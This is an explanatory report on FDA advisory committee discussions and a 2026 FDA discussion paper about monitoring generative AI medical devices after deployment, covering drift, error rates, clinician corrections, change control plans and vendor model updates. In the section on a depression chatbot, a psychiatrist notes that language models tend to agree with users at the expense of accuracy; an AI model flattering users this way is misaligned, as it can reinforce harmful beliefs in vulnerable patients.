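# The FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee on Monitoring Generative AI Medical Devices After Deployment

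## What the committee is and what FDA asked it

The Digital Health Advisory Committee is a panel of outside experts that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on digital health technologies. FDA regulates medical devices and has authorized well over a thousand that contain some form of artificial intelligence (AI). That AI typically does a narrow job, such as outlining a structure on a scan or estimating a patient's risk of a disease. Generative AI, which powers chatbots like ChatGPT, produces new text, images or sound that resemble the data it learned from. The committee discussed medical devices built on generative AI in November 2024 and again in November 2025, when it focused on mental health. Both meetings dealt in part with what happens after a device reaches patients, when its answers may get worse and someone needs to detect the decline.

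FDA announced the committee in October 2023. It first met on 20 and 21 November 2024, chaired by Ami Bhatt, according to FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024). The committee has nine core voting members, including the chair. FDA's commissioner, or someone acting for the commissioner, picks them for their knowledge of digital health, and the number of temporary members varies with each meeting's topic, according to the committee's web page.

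FDA says in its *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2024) that the committee's recommendations are non-binding but that the agency generally follows them. The 2024 advice does not rest on a recorded vote. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) lists points on which members "generally agreed" and others that they recommended, emphasized or only discussed. For many of these points, a reader cannot tell whether one member raised the idea or the whole panel backed it.

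### Which generative AI products are medical devices

FDA's device rules apply only to products that meet the legal definition of a medical device. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device, roughly, as an article whose intended use is to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body by non-chemical means. In law, "intended use" means the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labeling. Their statements, the product's design and the way they distribute it can be evidence of that intent. A GenAI-enabled device is a medical device whose output or function depends on generative AI.

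FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the agency's background document for the 2024 meeting, sorts generative products into three groups. Some are probably not devices: teaching tools for clinicians, hospital administration software, and wellness apps unrelated to any disease. Others may be devices, but FDA considers the risk low and chooses not to enforce the requirements, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Its examples are products that automate simple tasks for clinicians or generate reminders for patients with chronic diseases. FDA concentrates its oversight on the third group, which is software that analyzes an individual patient's information and gives a clinician specific output for diagnosis or treatment, or that recommends a diagnosis or treatment directly to a patient.

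Clinical decision support, software that helps a clinician decide what to do, falls into more than one of these groups. Congress excluded some of it from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026 and extended enforcement discretion to some software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The independent review condition is hard to apply to generative AI because a language model's fluent explanation may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

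FDA's own example of a hard case is a product that summarizes a patient's visit, which looks like an administrative task. Generative models sometimes hallucinate, producing false content that reads as authentic, so the summary may contain a diagnosis that nobody raised during the visit. The product would then have supplied a diagnosis, regardless of its labeled use. FDA wrote that a poorly controlled product may behave outside its stated use in ways that would attract device oversight, but it set no threshold for how often that must happen before oversight applies.

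The same document gives a second example. FDA exercises enforcement discretion over an ordinary app that looks up whether an herb and a drug interact. A generative version sold for the same purpose might direct the patient to a different combination, which would be a new device function. Or it might give false information about the interaction, in which case it might still not be a device, even though it would be more dangerous than the app it replaced.

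The boundary remains unsettled. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the glucose sensor company Dexcom had added AI-generated wellness recommendations to its over-the-counter sensors without a premarket submission. Dexcom said it did not need one. General-purpose chatbots fall outside FDA's current oversight, even though many people consult them about their mental health.

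### What FDA can require of a device

FDA puts each device in Class I, II or III, and the requirements increase with the risk. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no FDA review before sale. For the others there are three main routes to market:

- Premarket Approval, for high-risk devices.
- De Novo classification, for low- to moderate-risk devices with no comparable device legally on the market.
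- 510(k) notification, for low- to moderate-risk devices that do have such a counterpart, called a predicate.

Under the 510(k) route, FDA's largest premarket program, the manufacturer (the company legally responsible to FDA for the finished device) has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to the predicate in intended use and technology. In 2024 FDA thought that if the predicate contained no generative AI, a new device that did would probably have different technological characteristics that raised different questions of safety and effectiveness. Such a finding rules out substantial equivalence and can lead the manufacturer to use the De Novo route instead.

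After authorization, general controls apply to nearly every device. They include registering the manufacturing site, listing the device, maintaining a quality system, and reporting adverse events, corrections and removals to FDA. Adverse event reporting has a weakness for generative products because it begins only when someone connects a harm or malfunction with the device, and a plausible false sentence in a patient's record may never prompt a report.

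For Class II devices, FDA can also set special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device. In the 2024 document, it mentioned two that would suit generative AI: mandatory postmarket monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence about how a device performs once in use, and a duty to notify when the device is not performing as intended. FDA therefore already had a legal means of requiring monitoring, but it had not settled what the monitoring should consist of.

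### Why testing before sale was not enough

Conventional device testing depends on assembling a representative sample of the cases a device will handle, running them and scoring the results. This works for software that takes one type of scan and returns a yes or no, but much less well for a device that accepts free text, because users can describe symptoms in any words, add laboratory values and ask for several things at once. FDA judged it unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input and noted that a slight change in phrasing can alter the response. The agency still held this view in 2026. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), from a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes FDA's statement that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical."

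The same question can also produce different answers, because a language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and usually chooses with some randomness. One correct answer in a test is therefore weak evidence, and the tester has to repeat the question many times to learn how often the device gets it wrong.

Scoring the answers is also difficult. According to FDA's minutes, FDA scientist Aldo Badano reviewed the main methods at the 2024 meeting. Standard benchmark datasets allow large-scale comparison, but a model may do well on them only because it has fitted their particular data. Expert reviewers can judge clinical relevance, but they are expensive and somewhat subjective. Automated scoring by another model takes less expert time but needs careful oversight, partly because information can leak between the model being tested and the one grading it.

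Even a perfect test would cover only the version tested, and the foundation model in a GenAI-enabled device may change later. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that other developers adapt for particular products, and it is usually not a medical device itself. The device manufacturer often gets the model from another company and may be unable to learn how that company trained it or on what data. The datasets are so large that even the original developer typically cannot know everything in them. The manufacturer may also have little control over later changes to the model. FDA compared this with its older guidance on off-the-shelf software, under which a manufacturer "generally gives up software life cycle control" but stays responsible for the device's safety and performance.

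FDA distinguishes locked models, which stay fixed until someone deliberately updates them, from unlocked models, which keep changing in use. The glossary in the 2024 document adds that a locked model gives the same output each time it receives the same input. Many generative models would fail that part of the definition even with every parameter frozen, because they select text partly at random. Locking a model also does not prevent the foundation model's developer from replacing it with a new version. As of November 2024, FDA had not authorized any unlocked AI-enabled device.

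FDA proposed to complement premarket testing with monitoring after deployment, as part of what it calls a total product lifecycle approach, which means overseeing a device from design through use and updates to retirement. The committee agreed, and wanted manufacturers to submit a monitoring proposal before authorization, especially where little is known about the foundation model. By 2026 FDA was considering going further. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, the agency asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorization in return for robust monitoring afterwards. Patients would then depend on the monitoring to catch errors that earlier testing had not ruled out.

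### The three postmarket questions

FDA gave the committee three topics in November 2024: premarket evaluation, risk management and postmarket performance monitoring. The questions on monitoring, which FDA (2024) numbered 3a, 3b and 3c, come to this:

- **3a, monitoring capabilities.** What must a monitoring system be able to do to establish that a device's output is still accurate, relevant and reliable, especially when the device adapts to new data?
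- **3b, many sites.** What strategies and tools would keep a device's performance consistent across multiple sites, given regional biases and differences in data, and allow comparison with the device that FDA authorized?
- **3c, outside AI services.** What methods and metrics would work for a device that sends queries to consumer-grade AI services which are not medical devices?

Question 3b is hard because hospitals differ in their patients, their equipment and the way their staff write notes. A good national average could hide a device's poor performance at one hospital. Question 3c concerns products built in layers. Suppose a manufacturer's app passes a patient's question to a commercial chatbot service, checks the reply and displays it. FDA would review the app as a device, but much of the answer would come from a service whose owner did not design it for medicine and may change it for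 reasons unrelated to patients.

FDA introduced these questions by predicting that many generative devices would undergo "continuous adjustment" after deployment, based on local data and user interactions. Yet it had never authorized an unlocked device, or a generative device of any kind. The committee therefore had to base its advice on older AI devices, research systems and hospitals' experience with other software.

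### From the 2024 meeting to the 2026 discussion paper

The main dates are these:

- **20–21 November 2024:** The committee discusses GenAI-enabled devices in general.
- **6 November 2025:** The committee discusses generative AI devices for mental health, including the evidence they need before sale and the monitoring they need afterwards.
- **18 August 2026:** FDA publishes a discussion paper on the regulation of GenAI-enabled devices.
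- **19 October 2026:** The period for public comment on the paper closes.

FDA says on its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate even proposed expectations for manufacturers. The agency also leaves open whether the approaches under discussion fall within its existing legal powers. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the paper. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that patients, healthcare providers and companies had sent in hundreds of comments.

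Covington says formal policy on generative AI devices could take months or years, as it did for AI devices in general. FDA published a discussion paper on those in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later. Before formal policy is in place, policy on AI devices has tended to emerge from FDA's authorizations of individual devices.

### Has FDA authorized a generative device?

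At the time of the 2024 meeting, FDA counted 950 authorized AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the total had passed 1,500 and that FDA had still not authorized a device that used generative AI. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the total at about 1,600 the same month, but the department's figure is more reliable.

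FDA has authorized no generative AI devices, partly because companies are cautious. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market keep to functions, such as administration, that do not trigger device rules. Some companies have obtained breakthrough designations, which bring closer contact with FDA and priority in review but do not permit sale. In late November 2026, the maker of software that drafts radiology reports announced the latest designation in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). FDA has also admitted generative products to a pilot program called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Some patients may therefore encounter generative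 devices under FDA oversight before the agency has authorized any.

UpDoc, prescription software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, complicates the official count. FDA cleared it as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The law firm McGuireWoods reported that in June 2026 its maker announced clearance for what it described as the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics cautions in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the announcement might refer to a later clearance.

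The two accounts may be compatible. According to FDA's decision summary, healthcare providers set each patient's treatment plan, and the software has separate conversation and clinical services. Innolitics infers that a language model conducts the conversation while fixed rules calculate the dose. FDA reserves the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, and it may regard the conversation as peripheral. That would be a generous reading, because if the model records a patient's glucose level incorrectly, the fixed rules will calculate a dose from the wrong number.

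## How drift and errors can be detected in use

Showing that a product like UpDoc has deteriorated requires comparing how often it makes an error now with how often it used to. One incorrectly recorded glucose level is not enough, because the product may have made the same kind of mistake at the same rate since launch. The committee spent most of the second day of its 2024 meeting on how to get this information.

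### Four meanings of "the device got worse"

The least serious explanation for an error is random variation. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees clinical AI at Radiology Partners, the largest radiology practice in the US, showed the committee part of an AI-drafted report on narrowed blood vessels. The dictated narrowings were 70%, 30% and 40%, but the AI wrote 70%, 40% and 40%. According to FDA's transcript, Kottler said the wrong figure could also have been 300. A language model that picks its words partly at random will make some errors like this throughout its use, and a second attempt at the same report might be correct. Only a rise in the error rate, measured over many outputs, is evidence of decline.

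Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a device receives, compared with the data it was developed or tested on. Keith Dreyer, chief data science officer at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, described a typical case. Someone changed the slice thickness on a CT scanner, which is the depth of tissue each cross-sectional image covers. The AI software had not changed, but its developers had not trained it on the new setting, and it began to report fractures that did not exist. Radiologists could still read the new images, so they had no reason to suspect a problem. Dreyer said that in such cases the hospital either stops using the software on those scans or changes the scanner's settings.

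A device can also lose its clinical relevance while remaining as accurate as ever, and monitoring that tracks only accuracy might miss this. UC San Diego Health introduced an AI tool in early 2020 that looked for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. Christopher Longhurst, the health system's chief clinical and innovation officer, told the committee that over that summer the tool changed a clinical decision, usually whether to test for the virus, for one in five patients who had an X-ray. By the fall, tests were widely available, and doctors no longer needed an X-ray to decide whom to test. The hospital dropped the tool by the end of the year.

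Finally, the model may have changed. Committee member Pratik Shah, who studies the clinical use of generative AI at the University of California, Irvine, recalled that ChatGPT would decline to answer questions about elections. Another member, Thomas Radman of the National Institutes of Health, said the restriction was added after people found bias in the answers. If a medical device relied on such a service, a similar restriction could stop the device from answering a question it had answered the day before, and its manufacturer might have no say in the change.

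Performance drift is a change over time in how well a device does its task. Data drift or a changed model can cause it, but neither always does. The remedy depends on the cause. A hospital can reset a scanner to correct data drift, but that won't repair a changed language model. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist on the committee, wanted monitoring to separate these product failures from implementation failures, where the device works but staff haven't been trained to use it.

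Shah also warned against confusing data drift with an out-of-distribution case, which is a single input of a kind that was rare or missing in the training data. A device may fail a patient with an unusual disease on its first day in use, before the data have drifted.

### How a good average hides a failing hospital

Dreyer's group has about 15 hospitals and runs AI on about 15,000 exams a day. He told the committee that when a device's overall accuracy drops from 92% to 91%, his staff look for a place in the data where it has dropped from 95% to 5%, and they typically find one.

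A calculation based on Dreyer's figures illustrates how a small drop in average accuracy can hide severe failures at a few sites. If accuracy falls by 90 percentage points at the failing sites, stays the same everywhere else, and drops by one point overall, the failing sites must hold one ninetieth of all cases, or about 1.1%. Dreyer spoke of a device used with 8 million patients. With one exam each, about 89,000 of them would be at sites where the device is now wrong 95% of the time.

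An overall average can also conceal poor performance for some groups of patients. Jackson described a device that performs at 80% overall but at 20% for some communities and 100% for others. A quarter of patients could be in the 20% group and the average would still be 80%.

### Automated checks

For devices used at many sites, the committee recommended comparing each site's data with the device's training data, according to FDA's minutes. This could have caught Dreyer's scanner problem before anyone reported a false fracture, provided the comparison included slice thickness and not just patients' ages and sexes. Kottler wanted the software to warn the radiologist whenever a scan fell outside the training data, because a general label describing that data is little help to someone reading a scan.

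Comparing a device's inputs with the training data cannot detect a change in the model, because the inputs may have stayed the same. It also requires access to the foundation model's training data, which the manufacturer of a GenAI-enabled device often lacks. The committee acknowledged this lack of access and asked for new tools to characterize foundation models, but did not specify them. A manufacturer could at least compare a hospital's inputs with the cases it used to test the finished device.

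Automated audits can detect changes in a model. Shah described the usual method in research laboratories. Researchers keep a reference set of cases, run the model on it, and record the average result and how much the results vary. After any change, they run the set again and use the normal spread to tell a real decline from random variation. But a fixed set goes out of date. If every scan in it has the old slice thickness, the audit will miss errors the device makes on scans with the new thickness.

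Yujan Shrestha of the consultancy Innolitics proposed an audit that uses new test cases every night. A powerful AI model would generate synthetic cases from a hospital's own data and supply the correct answers, and software would compare those answers with the device's output. His example was a hypothetical device that sorts medical scans by reading the labels attached to the image files. The comparison is easy for that device because the set of possible answers is limited, but it would be much harder for a device that writes paragraphs. In either case, mistakes in the AI model's answers would distort the audit.

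A related method is ensembling, in which several other models do the same task as the device and a person reviews the cases where they disagree. Kottler pointed out that these models can be smaller and cheaper than the device, and that the check can run before the radiologist sees the result. The check will miss any error that all the models make. In one of her examples, the AI attributed fluid in a male patient's pelvis to a ruptured ovarian cyst, a common explanation in women. Other models trained on similar reports might make the same mistake.

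### Learning from clinicians' corrections

When a device drafts text for a clinician to edit, the edits are a record of its errors. Dreyer proposed monitoring report-drafting software by saving both the AI's draft and the final report, then sending the differences to a national registry run by the American College of Radiology. He argued that this works even if the device keeps learning, because it measures how much work the clinician had to do on each draft.

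Kottler's team at Radiology Partners carried out a more thorough version. They studied a generative AI tool that reads a radiologist's dictated findings and drafts the "impression", the part of the report that explains what the findings mean for the patient. Kottler said the tool was used in 40% of radiology practices and was not under FDA guidance. The team compared the AI draft with the radiologist's signed version for 3,000 reports from across the practice. A panel of radiologists then judged whether the errors were clinically significant.

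Clinically significant errors appeared in 4.8% of the AI drafts. FDA's minutes give two figures for the reports after editing, 1% and 0.5%. According to the FDA transcript, the 0.5% figure counts only reports with AI errors that radiologists missed. Radiologists introduced new errors in another 0.5% while dictating their corrections, so the error rate in the final reports was 1%. Kottler's claim of a 90% improvement covers only the AI's own errors. The rate of all clinically significant errors fell by about 79%, from 4.8% to 1%.

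The study could not show whether radiologists do better with the tool than without it. Shah asked how many errors radiologists make on their own, and Kottler answered that published estimates range from 5% to 30%. She could answer only partly from her own data, in which the radiologist noticed a mistake in the dictated findings in 1.7% of cases because the AI had repeated it in the draft.

The study's list of error types may have more practical value. The AI mixed up numbers and dates and guessed details the radiologist had left out, such as whether a thighbone was the left or the right. It also recommended unnecessary follow-up scans and omitted important findings. Kottler argued that telling radiologists to be careful with every report achieves little when only 5 in 100 contain an error, but that they can learn to double-check numbers and left-right labels.

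Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, objected to treating one clinician's edit as the correct answer. He said that when the AI and the doctor disagree, nobody knows whether the AI is right 10% or 90% of the time. He would rather compare the AI with the combined judgment of ten radiologists, or check the final diagnosis and outcome after the patient's care is complete. In a study he published of 248 consecutive hospital cases, radiology supplied only about a third of the diagnoses, so much of the relevant evidence comes from elsewhere.

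Dreyer replied that his group records the work of 500 physicians over long periods instead of relying on one doctor's opinion of one scan. A drop in agreement stands out in those records. In his experience, the cause is usually a changed scanner setting, not a radiologist's choice of words.

Both have a point, because they want to measure different things. With enough cases, the quirks of individual doctors average out, and a sudden change in the number of corrections is good evidence that something has happened, but it doesn't measure how accurate the device is. Kottler's results support Elkin on accuracy, because some of the radiologists' edits introduced errors and some uncorrected drafts were wrong. Without the expert panel, her team would have counted those edits as AI mistakes and those drafts as AI successes.

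Counting corrections can also mislead. If clinicians come to trust the device and stop reading its drafts closely, they will correct less, and the device will appear to improve. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, suggested tracking the time clinicians spend overseeing the output, which would help reveal this. Some places also have no expert to make corrections. Committee member Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist, raised the case of an emergency doctor in a community hospital who would largely depend on the AI's reading. For that doctor's patients, 4.8% is probably a better guide to the risk than 1%.

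### The cost of judging free text

Dale Webster, a research director at Google, told the committee how his company monitors its medical imaging AI. It takes a random sample of images from each site and sends them, with the AI's grades, to a central team for checking. Webster expected the same process to work for generative AI except for the checking. An image either shows signs of a disease or does not, so a computer can count the right answers. As a contrast, he cited a language model's answer, about 100 words long, to a question about how people catch toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. Such an answer can be accurate but incomplete or unhelpful to the person who asked. Google's researchers had clinicians rate answers on several scales, including possible harm, faulty reasoning and missing content. Webster called this human review slow and costly.

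A rough calculation shows how much review is needed. Suppose a hospital treats Kottler's 4.8% as its known normal error rate and wants to detect a rise to 7%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. For a one-sided test, the number of reports that clinicians must review is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.048 × 0.952) + 0.842 × √(0.07 × 0.93)) / (0.07 − 0.048)]² ≈ 660

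Those 660 reports would contain about 32 errors at the old rate and 46 at the new one. A group of 15 hospitals would need about 9,900 reviews each time if it checked every hospital separately, since a group average could mask a failure at one of them. Checking monthly would also produce about nine false alarms a year if nothing had changed.

Webster predicted in 2024 that a few accepted metrics and some automation would arrive fairly soon for the most common uses of generative AI, and much later for the rest. Language models have improved greatly since then and could do much of the first reading. Clinicians would still need to review a sample of the grading model's decisions, partly because that model can change too.

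### Outcomes and registries

The committee also wanted manufacturers to define performance measures for each group of patients a device is meant to serve, and to monitor each group's outcomes. Outcomes are the best test of whether a device is still worth using. At UC San Diego, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, reduced deaths even though the hospital gave up some accuracy to warn clinicians sooner.

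But outcomes arrive late and have many causes. Kottler said that her practice often lacks the hospital records it would need to follow patients, and Dreyer said it is very difficult to establish two years later whether a scan saved someone. As a compromise, Maddox suggested checking whether the immediate medical decision was right. If a device helps an emergency doctor rule out a blood clot in the lung, for instance, the hospital can soon find out whether the patient had one. Small groups of patients remain a problem because each group needs a large enough sample of its own.

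Registries can help by pooling cases from many hospitals, but they contain only what people send them. Elkin said voluntary reporting, as with vaccine side effects, captures only about 8% of true cases. He wanted devices to automatically report a random sample of their uses, as well as any suspected failures. Radman suggested a button that would report an error to both the manufacturer and an independent database. Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, said patients who find a mistake today have nobody to report it to.

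### A chatbot for depression

Most of these methods rely on a clinician to read the output. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a summary of the committee's meeting on 6 November 2025, describes a harder case. FDA asked members to consider a hypothetical prescription device, based on a large language model, that provides therapy at home to adults with major depressive disorder who are not seeing a therapist.

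Committee members asked manufacturers to monitor devices after sale for performance drift, track how much patients use them, and give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. They also wanted to prevent "scope creep", in which a product gradually takes on uses it was not authorized for.

Some of these signals are hard to interpret. A patient who talks to the chatbot for three hours a day may be benefiting from it or becoming dependent on it. Patients' ratings may also be misleading. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee that language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, so a patient might highly rate a conversation that reinforced a harmful belief.

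If the chatbot overlooks a hint that a patient is suicidal, the patient is unlikely to report it, so the most dangerous error may produce no signal. Members wanted manufacturers to measure the rate of such misses before selling the device. To measure it in use, someone would have to read conversations that the software had classified as safe.

Nicholas Jacobson led the randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth. He told the committee that software flagged signs of a crisis while staff reviewed every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary. That is about as complete as monitoring can be, but it would be very expensive for a product with hundreds of thousands of users. Two speakers from MIT proposed that FDA require manufacturers to let outside researchers test therapy chatbots with simulated patients, including some in crisis. Such tests protect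 privacy and can be repeated after every update, but real patients may say things the researchers did not think of.

FDA then asked about versions that people could buy without a prescription, including some that would diagnose depression or several related conditions without a clinician. Members considered all of these much riskier and wanted stronger monitoring and ways to transfer patients to human care. They wanted clinicians to continuously oversee use by children and adolescents, even for prescribed versions.

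Two public speakers doubted that FDA could rely so heavily on monitoring. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that FDA should examine the risk of drift before it authorizes a device. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, thought it nearly impossible for an agency with FDA's resources to evaluate products that change constantly.

### What FDA has proposed since

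When the committee met in 2025, FDA was already asking the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in general in real use. Law (2025), in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, reported that the agency wanted practical ways to detect, assess and mitigate changes in performance over time, and had set a 1 December deadline for comments. Dreyer had urged monitoring a year earlier, when he told the committee that about a thousand AI devices were already on the market without it.

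FDA's 2026 discussion paper raises repeated benchmarking, clinician review of sampled outputs, and drift detection as monitoring methods. Repeating a benchmark can reveal that the model has changed, and drift detection can reveal that a scanner has changed. Clinicians who review a sample may notice errors from either cause, as long as the sample includes enough cases from each hospital.

How much monitoring a device needs should depend on its risk, as Dreyer argued in 2024. According to Covington, the 2026 paper rates risk by how strongly the software steers the user toward an action, or acts on its own, and by the consequences of a wrong output. A tool that drafts text for a radiologist to check would therefore need less monitoring than a chatbot that treats depression without supervision.

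The three methods could all have missed that UC San Diego's X-ray tool was no longer useful. Its readings could have matched the benchmark, its inputs could have stayed the same, and clinicians could have approved every sampled result. The hospital would have found the problem only by asking whether the tool still changed what doctors did.

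## Who controls changes to the device and its underlying model

UC San Diego stopped using its outdated X-ray tool. A manufacturer whose device is getting worse will usually want to repair it instead, and a substantial repair can require FDA's permission. The manufacturer of a GenAI-enabled device may also face changes it did not make, because another company often owns the foundation model.

FDA controls planned changes mainly through the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Once FDA authorizes a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. Plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington. Congress clarified FDA's authority over them in 2022, and manufacturers can now submit a plan for any kind of medical device through any of the three main routes to market.

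### How a change control plan works

FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It replaced FDA's 2024 version, which came out two weeks after the committee's first meeting, so Jessica Paulsen, an FDA associate director for digital health, could present only a draft to the committee. According to Baumhardt (2025), the draft and the 2024 version barely differed in the required parts of a plan and the eligible changes.

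Suppose the manufacturer of the fracture software that failed on a new slice thickness wants to retrain it for thinner slices. Its plan would begin by describing the modifications in enough detail for FDA to judge whether the device would remain safe and effective. The manufacturer would specify the new range of slice thicknesses, whether the update installs automatically or manually, and whether every hospital gets the same version.

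The next part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release the change. It covers where the new scans will come from, how experts will establish the right answer for each, and what the retraining should achieve. It also sets the performance measures, statistical analysis and passing score before the manufacturer tests the new version. The protocol describes how and when the update will be released and how users will be told, and can also include a plan for monitoring the device.

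In the last part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and shows how the protocol controls the risks. For instance, retraining on thin slices might make the software worse on thick ones, so the protocol would have to test both.

Once FDA has authorized the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can retrain the software, run the tests and release the new version if it passes. FDA recommends that the labeling then describe the change and the device's current performance.

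By law, changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan could not be used to turn the fracture software into a tumor detector. FDA also wants each change to be specific and testable, and to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. If the retrained software fails its tests, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Minor changes that never required a submission do not need a plan.

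### What the committee endorsed

Paulsen presented PCCPs to the committee alongside special controls. Her example of a special control came from Sepsis ImmunoScore, software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from health records and laboratory tests. FDA was concerned about bias and missing or poor data, so it required manufacturers of that type of device to carry out a postmarket performance management plan. A PCCP, by contrast, permits a manufacturer to make changes.

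According to FDA's transcript, she then raised open questions about devices that adapt in use. She asked how specific a plan can be about an algorithm that keeps changing, and what limits could contain automatic updates. She also asked how a manufacturer should monitor a device that adapts differently at each hospital, and how the labeling would stay current.

The committee called PCCPs a useful framework for monitoring devices locally and across multiple sites, and encouraged FDA to build on them. A PCCP may include monitoring, but its purpose is to authorize changes, so it only partly serves the use the committee endorsed. FDA's minutes record no answer to Paulsen's question about how specific a plan must be, which matters most when another company controls the model.

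### When the vendor changes the model

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers only changes that the manufacturer specifies in advance. The vendor of a foundation model may change it without the manufacturer specifying the change or even knowing about it, so a PCCP alone does not cover such changes.

A PCCP covers only specified changes, but a specification can be more or less general. A manufacturer might propose to adopt the vendor's next version if it passes a fixed set of tests. That plan would specify the tests precisely but not how the new model will differ from the old one. The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), sees a tension here because generative systems may evolve in ways that are difficult to specify fully beforehand.

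A general plan is easier to defend for a narrow device. If software can give only ten answers, a good test can check all ten, but software that writes paragraphs could pass the same kind of test and still fail on something nobody thought to include.

Whether the vendor can change the model without the manufacturer knowing depends on how the manufacturer gets it. Keith Dreyer told the committee that some makers of report-drafting software build a dedicated radiology model and control it as part of the device, while others adapt a general-purpose model that keeps changing. He thought the latter were obliged to test it continuously. If a manufacturer runs its own copy of a model on its own computers, the vendor's updates don't affect that copy.

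A manufacturer that rents a model over the internet can ask the vendor for a fixed version, a practice developers call version pinning. While the vendor honors that arrangement, the model changes only when the manufacturer decides to switch. But vendors usually retire old versions eventually, and the manufacturer then has to switch by the vendor's deadline, whether or not the replacement is fit for patients.

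A contract can require the vendor to give notice of changes. Hall Render advises companies to check their contracts and technical controls for versioning, update notices, audit rights and contingency plans. But notice does not let the manufacturer block a change, and a clause that covers only new versions may miss a change in what the model refuses to answer or how it formats its output.

The best protection is to test the new version before switching, which is possible only if the vendor offers both versions for a while. If the vendor gives no notice, the manufacturer can test only after the change. Innolitics recalls in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that in October 2024 it proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch a cloud vendor changing a model unexpectedly. Even if that test worked perfectly, the device could run on the new model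 for a day before anyone noticed, which could mean about 15,000 reports at Dreyer's hospital group.

FDA's quality rules may not apply to the change either. Lenz explains that these rules require new verification of a device already on the market when its design changes. A generative device may change continuously, with no distinct event to trigger that verification.

The argument therefore applies in full only to a manufacturer that uses a vendor's model and cannot keep it on a fixed version. Other manufacturers could use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to manage a switch to a new version, if they have time to test it and FDA accepts "the vendor's next version" as a specific enough change.

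### A worked example

A hypothetical device drafts the findings section of chest X-ray reports for radiologists to check, using version A of an outside vendor's model. FDA has authorized the device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that allows a move to the vendor's next version if it passes a test on a stored set of 2,000 X-rays. The new version must make clinically significant errors in no more than 5% of its drafts and miss no more than 6 of the 100 collapsed lungs in the set.

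The vendor announces that it will replace version A with version B in 90 days, and the manufacturer tests both:

| | Version A | Version B | Limit in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with significant errors, of 2,000 | 96 (4.8%) | 80 (4.0%) | 100 (5%) |
| Collapsed lungs missed, of 100 | 4 | 12 | 6 |

Version B is better on average, but it misses three times as many collapsed lungs, which can kill a patient within hours. The predetermined change control plan (PCCP) does not authorize the switch to Version B.

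If the plan allows it, the manufacturer could rewrite the instructions its software sends to the model and test again. It should use new X-rays for the second test. Otherwise it might keep adjusting the instructions until they happened to suit the 100 collapsed lungs in the stored set. If version B passes, the manufacturer can release it, update the labeling and tell the hospitals.

If version B keeps failing, the manufacturer would probably need a new submission to release it, perhaps with a warning that it is unreliable for collapsed lungs. If FDA's review took longer than the 90 days, the manufacturer would have to suspend the device. The manufacturer would also need a new submission for version B to recommend treatments, however well the model scored, because that would go beyond drafting findings.

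If the vendor switched to version B overnight without telling anyone, a nightly test would reveal the missed collapsed lungs the next morning, and the manufacturer could turn the device off. The test would not show why version B was worse. The PCCP also could not cover the reports drafted in the meantime, because the manufacturer had not completed the required tests before release. If the stored test set contained no collapsed lungs, the manufacturer would see only an improvement.

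### What a manufacturer can learn about the model

The committee addressed opaque foundation models in its answer to question 3c, on devices that query outside AI services. It encouraged disclosing what is in the model and, where that is impossible, reducing the resulting uncertainty in other ways. It also stressed the need to assess whether the model's training data represent the patients the device will serve.

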